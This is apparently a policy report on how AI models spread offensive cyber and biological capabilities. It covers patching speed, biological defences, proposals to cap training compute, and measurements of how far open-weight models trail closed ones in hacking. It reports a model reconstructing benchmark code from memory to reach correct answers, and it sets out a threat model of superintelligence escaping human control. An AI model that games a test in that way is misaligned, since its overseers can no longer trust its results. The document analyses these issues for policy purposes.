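A patch protects nobody until people install it. In October, Linux developers fixed a kernel flaw, reported by an Anthropic researcher, that an attacker could trigger over the internet without logging in. The fix changed only four lines of code, but two weeks later Ubuntu and Red Hat, two widely used versions of Linux, were still preparing their updates. About 2.1 million servers were reachable through the feature that Anthropic's demonstration attack used, and a researcher had already seen strangers scanning for them. In the meantime, administrators who knew about the problem could protect their servers by switching off the feature or blocking an obscure kind of traffic.

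Publishing a patch also helps attackers, because the changed lines show where the flaw was. Google found at least one criminal or state operation that no longer needs a person to turn a new patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Defenders are automating too. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, now lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished reviewing them. Customers who do this get protection sooner but run a greater risk that an update breaks something.

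Hackaday reported that Microsoft issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 up to mid-November, or nearly 500 a month, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Of the roughly 95,000 flaws that researchers publicly catalogued in 2026, only about 200 appear on the American government's list of exploited vulnerabilities. An organisation can therefore greatly reduce its risk by installing a small number of updates very quickly, provided it can tell which ones matter. Federal agencies had three days to fix one flaw that attackers were already using in November.

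The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence body, now advises organisations to patch even faster, within hours rather than days. It issued the advice after two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* summarises the advice, which also includes taking unnecessary systems off the internet, replacing exposed systems that organisations can't patch or monitor, keeping tested backups and rehearsing the response to a break-in. The NCSC also told organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

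Much of this is ordinary good practice, and most of it needs no access to a restricted model. Many organisations fall far short of it. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported Moody's finding that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

Patching also cannot stop attacks that exploit a flaw before a patch exists, which is why the NCSC's advice to monitor networks continuously matters. Some attackers do this. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited one such flaw in VMware's server-management software for more than two months before the company released a fix.

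### Why biology differs

Toner also suggested ways to use the buffer to prepare for biological attacks. Governments could extend the screening of DNA orders, which Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had promoted, and stockpile protective equipment. They could also improve outbreak detection and invest in broad-spectrum antivirals or a universal flu vaccine, which would work against threats nobody had identified in advance. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that governments also track access to dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in defences.

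Early access to a model helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, the same model can find a flaw, demonstrate it, draft a repair and test the result within a day, and a company can then send the repair to millions of computers. A biological model may propose a drug or vaccine just as quickly, but people still have to test it in laboratories and clinical trials, manufacture it and deliver it to patients. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Researchers have been trying to develop a universal flu vaccine for decades.

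Biological attackers also face slow steps. They must obtain materials and equipment and have practical skills that are hard to learn from text, whereas a hacker with a working exploit can use it at once. Screening DNA orders therefore looks attractive. It works whether or not the attacker used AI, and governments can require it without waiting for a scientific discovery. Its weakness is that an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders.

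Work on different biological defences therefore needs to start at different times. Screening and stockpiles might be ready within a lag of a year or so if governments act promptly, but new vaccines and antivirals won't be unless work on them starts long before the capability appears. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She relied partly on OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

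### Would a few months be enough?

Supporters of compute controls can reply that defenders need time to prepare, and that controls can help provide it. Holding back Mythos could help Anthropic give defenders that time only until someone else released an equally capable model. The fewer developers have the chips to train such a model, the longer a restricted release can last. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that good testing before release could give defenders more time to prepare, although they doubt that limits on proliferation can provide more than a few months.

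Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that in August 2026 UK AISI estimated the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Glasswing had been running for nearly seven months when Anthropic updated its dashboard in November, and 4,458 disclosed flaws still had no known patch. By the formula given earlier, an export control that doubles an excluded developer's computing costs adds about six months of delay. At the recent pace of repair, maintainers would fix about 600 more flaws in that time. The gain could be large if those are the most dangerous flaws, but most of the backlog would remain. Hiring people to review and repair the code might achieve more than the extra six months, and doing both would achieve more than either alone.

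Governments can also waste the time that delay gives them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that preparation is weak because governments find it easier to restrict a few AI companies than to pass laws, fund defences and coordinate many agencies. If they are right, a longer delay won't help much until that changes. But their case for resilience depends on the same governments, and some defences will be late even if officials start now.

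The number of attacks so far doesn't settle whether a few months are enough. VulnCheck had traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic by November and found that attackers had exploited only two. The flaws may never have been very useful to attackers, defenders may have fixed them in time, or few attackers may yet have a model good enough to find and use them. The OpenSSH developers, who maintain software for logging in to remote computers, have seen other researchers independently rediscover flaws that AI tools had already found. Attackers with similar tools could do the same, so keeping quiet about an unpatched flaw doesn't guarantee that it stays secret.

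Better evidence would come from following a capability from its restricted release until an open-weight model matches it. In cybersecurity, a few months between the two would look sufficient if maintainers fixed serious flaws faster than new reports arrived, and if hospitals, schools and small utilities installed the patches before attackers could turn the flaws into exploits. Successful attacks on those organisations would also have to stay roughly level in the year after the open model appeared. In biology, expert testers would have to find that suppliers almost always refused disguised orders for dangerous DNA. For pathogens that screening can't stop, a treatment or vaccine would have to reach patients within months of the first warning.

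## The case for capping training runs

Export controls and better defences both leave companies free to train more dangerous models. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, want governments to be able to stop that training, because they think control becomes far harder once a model exists. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments should preserve the option to halt such training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), including Barnett, drafted a treaty to implement a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

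They worry less about misuse than about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which they think could escape human control and cause human extinction. They think humanity could probably survive disasters such as cyberattacks and new biological weapons, but add that a halt would reduce those risks too. Before their draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

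### Why control is harder after training

Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of a few chips can run it. A government that wants to prevent training can look for large data centres, but to prevent people from using the finished model, it has to watch every small cluster that could hold a copy.

Deleting a dangerous model after training doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove that no copy survives. If a company erased a model after finding that it could design a pandemic pathogen, other governments would want that proof. Training creates many copies, because developers spread a model's weights across machines and save numerous versions along the way. The weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even if tamper-proof logs recorded the whole training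 run, someone might reconstruct the weights from physical traces such as the chips' power use. The developer could do this more easily than any outsider, since it owns the hardware.

Barnett concludes that once such a model exists, the minimum response should be to monitor everything its developer runs and conduct surveillance for leaked weights. Even that might come too late, because someone could have copied the weights before the surveillance began.

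He applies the argument to all "catastrophically dangerous" models, which include models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could substantially help to develop harmful ones, and models that someone could modify to do either. This makes the category very broad, and a government could not easily tell in advance whether a planned model belonged in it.

### What the agreement would require

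Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose rules for a training run would depend on how much compute it uses. They offer all the numbers in their proposal as best guesses that negotiators should revise.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
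| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

The ceiling is low by current standards. Beam's pretraining used about three times as much compute as it allows, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. Scher and colleagues chose a level at which they expect models to be harmless, even if algorithms improve somewhat. Other proposals set widely different thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews plans that would reserve training above 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP for a joint international laboratory, and another that includes a threshold of 2.5 × 10^25.

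Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute is used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer to limit compute because tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. They would use tests to adjust the compute limit, which regulators would lower when a new model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed.

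To enforce the ceiling, governments would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites that inspectors can visit. On 16 H100s, a developer would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, which would take under three hours on 100,000 H100s. The deadline looks optimistic because, according to an appendix to the draft, governments would need until the second year to register clusters of about 16 chips.

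The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and production would stop at any factory it could not monitor. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would have to give up or disable its large clusters first. Members could respond to a country that persisted in forbidden training with sanctions, then sabotage, and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres.

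The agreement would let people keep using existing models, so joining it would mean giving up less than joining a ban on AI chips. But if a dangerous model leaked, people could also run it without a declared site. The largest cluster that the agreement leaves unmonitored is sixteen H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would just fit.

### Why the agreement also restricts research

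A ceiling on compute doesn't stop algorithms from improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under the 10^24 ceiling in a little over four years. Barnett cites estimates as high as a factor of 60 a year, which would shorten this to about 14 months.

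Researchers also need compute for the experiments behind better algorithms, so a cap might slow that progress too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how large this effect would be. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining advances used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek. For each advance, he totaled the operations in the original publication's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware where possible.

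Many of the advances took little computation. The transformer, the basic design of both models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 advances took a negligible number of operations. Several of those nine perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could check them without training a whole model, though the checks often needed a lot of hardware.

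Barnett then asked how many of the advances researchers could still have made under a cap. They could have made about half if nobody had been able to use more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and also about half under a limit of eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight.

His figures also show that the proposed treaty's ceiling would have done little by itself. None of the 36 advances took as much as 10^24 FLOP, even with all of a paper's experiments added together, and 24 took less than 10^22 FLOP.

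The study has biases in both directions. Published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later work of showing that a method still works at larger scale, so the research took more compute than the figures show, and a cap might slow research more than they suggest. But researchers with little compute would use it more carefully, so a cap might also slow research less. The sample also leaves out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything that happens after pretraining.

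Among advances that needed a substantial amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold each year. If that continues, half of such advances in 2028 will need at least 10^24 FLOP, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level may then slow progress.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some research directly. Their draft would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose models, on spreading a training run across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. It would not restrict research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to track many of them.

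### How governments could lose the option

Barnett's 2026 paper describes 15 developments, in four groups, that would make a cap harder or impossible to impose, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips or of new production | Owners defeating the monitoring of their chips |
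| Training limits | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI or greater gains from inference | Training spread across small sites; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate and copy itself without people | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Companies' influence; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

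Most of what he considers almost irreversible is knowledge or software. Governments can seize chips and reverse decisions about inspections, but they can't make researchers forget a published method or recall every copy of a model. The groups also affect one another. For example, better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run, so chips that governments have lost track of become a bigger problem.

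Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Governments might recognise one only after passing it, so he advises them to act early. His recommendations are much milder than the draft treaty's. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip-making concentrated in a few countries, pay for research on monitoring, require companies to report what their models can do, and begin talks between the United States and China. He also suggests that small buyers rent computing power in large data centres, where it is easier to monitor, instead of buying chips.

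Most of these steps would also suit someone who wants compute controls only to buy time for defences. Sastry and colleagues, for example, proposed a chip registry without endorsing a halt. The disagreement is about what governments should do with the information they collect.

### Objections to a cap

A cap also prevents whatever good the forbidden models would have done. Scher and colleagues concede this and propose exempting uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and keeping existing models available. The lost benefits include defenses against misuse. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, Anthropic might never have trained the model behind Project Glasswing. Attackers would have lacked an equally good model too, but skilled people could still have found the software flaws that Anthropic's model uncovered.

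The cap could also block harmless models, since nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues reply that the same ignorance makes it reckless to continue, because a developer could pass the dangerous level before anyone noticed. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify stopping. This reply depends heavily on how bad the disaster could be. Forbidding many harmless models may be justified if an error could end humanity, but governments can more reasonably wait for evidence and respond to it if the likely result is a wave of cyberattacks on hospitals.

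The research limits may be the hardest part to defend in a free society. Scher and colleagues call such limits "normally a bad idea" and hope to keep them narrow. They point out that American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, though the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. They also cite encryption controls as a precedent, since the American government kept encryption on its list of military goods until 1996. Kapoor and Narayanan use the same history as a warning. Scher and colleagues say that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work.

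They also respond to the objection that their plan would help authoritarian governments. Tracking researchers and gathering chips in a few places would create powers that officials could abuse. But they argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a worse threat to freedom. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near has less reason to accept those powers.

Finally, the United States and China would have to let each other's inspectors into their data centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and propose starting with smaller steps such as hotlines and sharing the locations of data centres. Barnett thinks leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspection today, but he cites the START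 treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed close monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Military data centres and secret research programmes would be especially difficult to inspect, because a country might refuse to let a rival in even if it had nothing to hide there.

The draft's inspection rules also have a weakness. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected secret site within 24 hours, but only if every member of the executive council agreed. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on spies, satellites and informants, who would be entitled to protection and asylum under the draft.

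### How much of the argument applies to misuse

The difference between training a model and running one matters just as much for misuse, and so does the fact that nobody can recall released weights. Scher and colleagues also argue that defences may come too late even where they would eventually work, and Project Glasswing's backlog of unpatched flaws supports this argument. They suggest that defences against biological weapons may never catch up.

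The argument about deletion is weaker because it mainly concerns whether rival governments can trust each other, and a criminal can't use a copy that stays inside a company. Restricted access like Anthropic's for Mythos Preview can therefore prevent a good deal of misuse while it lasts. The case for a cap is stronger where a single leak would be intolerable, as with a model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic pathogen.

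Yet the proposed ceiling is poorly suited to biology, because a dangerous specialised model might need as little compute as AlphaFold 2, well below the limit. The draft encourages drug discovery, which can use similar models. Inspectors would examine the data and code for any run above 10^22 FLOP and could halt one that worried them, so protection against dangerous biology models would depend on their judgement.

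In cybersecurity, a cap would come after some dangerous capabilities had already appeared, but it could still help. If a capability exists in a closed model but not yet in an open one, a cap could stop other developers from catching up through large training runs. This would give defenders more time while only a few companies had the capability. Others could still steal the model or try to reproduce the capability with less compute.

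Misuse alone is also a weaker reason for a halt lasting decades. Scher and colleagues want that much time mainly because they expect making superintelligence safe to be very hard. A government worried about attacks on hospitals could lift a cap once hospitals had secured their systems, and one worried about pandemics could wait for reliable DNA screening and faster vaccine development.

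## How long dangerous capabilities stay with a few developers

Defenders may have months or years to prepare, depending on how quickly others catch up with the first developer to reach a capability. If everyone had to train their own model, someone with a hundredth of the leader's compute would take at least a year to catch up, and perhaps more than four. But open-weight models, which anyone can download, have matched the hacking abilities of the best closed models within about four to eight months.

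### The delay when everyone trains their own model

The formula given earlier for budgets also works for compute. If better algorithms divide the training compute that a capability needs by *g* each year, a developer with *k* times less compute than the leader catches up after *t* years, where

*t* = ln(*k*)/ln(*g*).

Here *g* includes only better algorithms, while in the budget version it also included cheaper chips. Halving the follower's compute adds ln(2)/ln(*g*) years to the delay. The table uses four estimates of *g*.

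| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Delay with 100 times less compute | Extra delay if that compute is halved |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 7.6 months |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 4.6 months |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 3.0 months |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.0 months |

Above all, the formula assumes that nobody releases, steals or distils the leader's model. It also assumes that followers learn about new methods at once and that their compute stays fixed. If a follower doubles its compute every year, a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms has the same effect as a sixfold one, and the delay falls from 4.2 years to 2.6. Finally, the formula assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute in small training runs as in large ones.

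### Where the four estimates come from

The threefold estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation relating how well each model predicted text to its size, training data and date. The compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year, though the data were consistent with halving times from five to fourteen months. The estimate covers only pretraining, and it measures skill at predicting text, which is very different from a dangerous skill such as breaking into a network.

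Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. Few models have taken all the same tests, and older tests become too easy, so the researchers estimated every model's ability and every test's difficulty together on one scale. They then compared how much compute models from different dates had used to reach the same ability, and found that the amount fell about sixfold a year. Test scores also reflect reinforcement learning and other late stages of training, which the earlier method largely missed.

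The two highest figures come from Scher, the first author of the draft treaty, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025), a quick analysis of models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several levels of ability, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels Scher considered most informative was about 60-fold. The same data can give either figure, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on the higher one.

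Following the record-holders makes sense for misuse, since an attacker needs only the model that can do the job with the least training compute. But a model can look like a record-holder because its developer trained it on questions similar to the test, or because outsiders underestimated its training compute. The higher rates may also include some distillation, which is hard to tell apart from a better training method when only the final score is known. None of the four estimates is specific to hacking or biology.

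### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

Testers can measure open models' lag directly by finding an older closed model that performs as well as a new open one. In the most detailed attempt, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), UK AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

It first gave them 70 short tasks, each requiring a skill such as finding a software flaw, working out what an unfamiliar program does or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro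 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when new. The headline figure of four to seven months therefore describes the best open model, and others can be further behind.

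UK AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. "The Last Ones" also has no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that gets stuck may lack the skill for the next step or may have lost track of a long plan. But the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they probably underestimated them slightly.

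UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The lag seems to have shortened since then, but the two ranges overlap and the newer one is based on two models.

Later in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint test of Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American government's model-testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

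K3 did worse on ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model has to turn 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 scored 32% and the leading American models averaged 76%. K3 never reached the last stage, at which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability.

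Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. NIST called it the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity and estimated that it was about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag. On an index that the research group Epoch AI built from several cyber tests, GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

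### Why the measurements differ

Epoch AI estimates that open models are about four months behind on general ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, gives four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind when it came out, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, but CAISI put it at about eight. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) on general ability and with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on hacking. The GLM-5.2 lags in the table's CAISI rows are based on those dates.

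| Source | Open model | What the testers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
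| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | General ability | 8 months |
| NIST, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement over V4. CAISI used nine tests, including two that DeepSeek could not have trained on, and models often score higher on tests whose questions are public. The AI security company Irregular found a related problem when it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had used code reconstructed from memory, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so the problem doesn't necessarily make open models' lag look shorter than it is. But high scores on familiar code don't reliably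 show how well either kind of model would find flaws in a company's private software.

The measured lag also depends on how hard the task is. In November 2026, the Israeli company A Security built new web applications with hidden flaws, which no model could have seen before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, and that GLM-5.3 found 86%, as many as the best of five closed models. When several models find nearly all the flaws, the test can't show a lag between open and closed models. The company tested no Anthropic models and ran every model inside its own attack software, so the result is weak evidence about the hardest attacks.

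Vals AI, a testing company, compared open models with a restricted one in the same month. The tests used two simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarises a Wired article. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users, achieved about 81% of the goals, and a DeepSeek model achieved 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to break into one company to reach another. There, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's achieved 21. Estimating DeepSeek's lag in months would require an older closed model that did as well on the same tests. The scores do suggest that restricting access to Sol Daybreak withholds the last and hardest part of an attack more than the rest.

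### Thin evidence on biology

UK AISI warns against inferring anything about other abilities from its hacking results. The published evidence on biology is mostly about closed models. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models overtook biologists with PhDs on open-ended questions in early 2024, and by late that year they could write workable instructions for laboratory experiments. UK AISI also asked people without scientific training to write a procedure for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a feasible one than those who had only the internet. The models still struggled to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish.

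If open models trail by four to eight months in biology too, they had most of these abilities by about June 2026. This is a guess, because a company that focuses on coding could fall further behind in biology. A novice also might not be able to carry out a written procedure, even if it is feasible.

CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 included natural sciences, but a general science score doesn't show how much a model would help someone make a pathogen. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but this finding is about the model's safeguards, not how much it knows.

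Specialised biological models may have no lag, because academic groups build many of them and often publish the parameters with the paper. Outsiders then don't have to wait for a second developer to catch up. So little has been measured that a government would be unwise to count on a long lag in biology. It would be safer to assume that anyone can already get written advice at the level of 2025's best models, and to concentrate on the later steps, such as ordering DNA, where an attacker can still fail.

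### Why followers catch up sooner than the formula suggests

The formula assumes that an attacker has to train a model alone, but a well-funded company often trains one and releases its weights publicly. Suppose the best open developer has *k*o times less compute than the leader and holds back its finished model for *w* years. Everyone then gets the capability after ln(*k*o)/ln(*g*) + *w* years, including people who could never have trained a model. For GLM-5.3, *w* was about two weeks because Z.ai delayed releasing the weights to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

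A rough value for *k*o comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, who report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. No company uses its whole country's chips, but if the leading developers differ by a similar factor of seven, the formula gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Delay with 7 times less compute |
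|---|---|
| 3-fold | 21 months |
| 6-fold | 13 months |
| 16-fold | 8 months |
| 60-fold | 6 months |

The measured lags of four to eight months fit only the two fastest estimates of how quickly algorithms improve. Either algorithms are improving that quickly, or the open developers have had help that the slower estimates leave out.

Companies release model weights for commercial and political reasons, so they could decide to stop. DT Next's *AI Hegemony* describes open models as central to China's AI strategy, and these models have attracted many users because they are cheap and easy to adapt. If Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot all stopped publishing their weights, people without large amounts of compute would keep everything already released but wait much longer for new capabilities.

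#### Distillation

Distilling a rival's model can take millions of queries. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor *d*, it shortens the delay by ln(*d*)/ln(*g*) years. For example, a tenfold cut would remove 2.1 years at the threefold rate of progress, or ten months at the 16-fold rate. Because distillation can start only once the follower has access to the leader's model, it helps a company catch up but not overtake.

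OpenAI and Anthropic have accused DeepSeek of distilling their models, and Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The accusers are competitors and a government with a stake in the matter. The Decoder points to some indirect support for the accusation against Moonshot. K3 does much better on general tests than on hacking, and Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Fable's outputs would contain few examples of that skill to learn from.

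This would also explain why Epoch AI finds a longer lag in hacking than in general ability. But CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which was four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models made by unauthorised distillation don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability as an example.

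Z.ai's next step suggests how a follower can get around the blocked answers. GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), and Z.ai trained it specifically for cybersecurity. The company therefore made a large gain in two months without repeating the most compute-intensive stage of training. This kind of training suits hacking better than biology, because a computer can check automatically whether an attack worked, while many biology answers have to be checked in a laboratory.

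#### Better software around the model

A model usually works inside a harness, software that gives it tools, divides up the job and lets it retry after a failure. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that smaller open models with a sophisticated harness can equal frontier models. It cites the Czech company Aisle, which used a smaller, cheaper model to reproduce Mythos's results in finding flaws. UK AISI has seen a similar effect in ordinary programming, where the best outside harnesses in late 2024 raised the average success rate on a software engineering test by almost 40%.

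A downloaded model can become more dangerous months after testers have measured it if someone builds a better harness for it. Better harnesses also help closed models, so they may not change which models are most capable. But an attacker only needs to get past a particular defence, and a better harness may make the downloaded model capable enough to do that, even if a closed model would do it more easily.

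### The larger jumps since April 2026

UK AISI's July figures come from open models that matched closed ones from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking that UK AISI had ever recorded. UK AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat those gains. K3 completed no exploits in July, which made a longer lag for open models look likely.

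GLM-5.3 changed that within weeks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be chance. Kumari also reports that, on a separate Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

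Independent results matter because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued that such models need stronger safeguards. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study Firefox patches that had not yet reached users, and Bogaart and colleagues report that the model built working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Working from a patch is easier than finding a new flaw, but Firefox is real software with over 200 million users.

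The first of the large jumps in exploit writing took about five months to reach an open model, about the same lag as before. By then the leaders had probably improved further. In July, the best American models had reached the last stage on about half of the ExploitBench tasks, though the two sets of tests may have used different methods. The ability to carry out long attacks on networks looks harder to copy. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

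Forecasts of when open models will catch up vary. Z.ai's founder expected an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The NCSC expects open models to match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027, which implies a lag of four to sixteen months. Restricted access could push the lag towards the upper end, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't query. But Z.ai's progress with GLM-5.3 suggests that a company with a good base model can improve its hacking abilities considerably by training it directly on hacking tasks.

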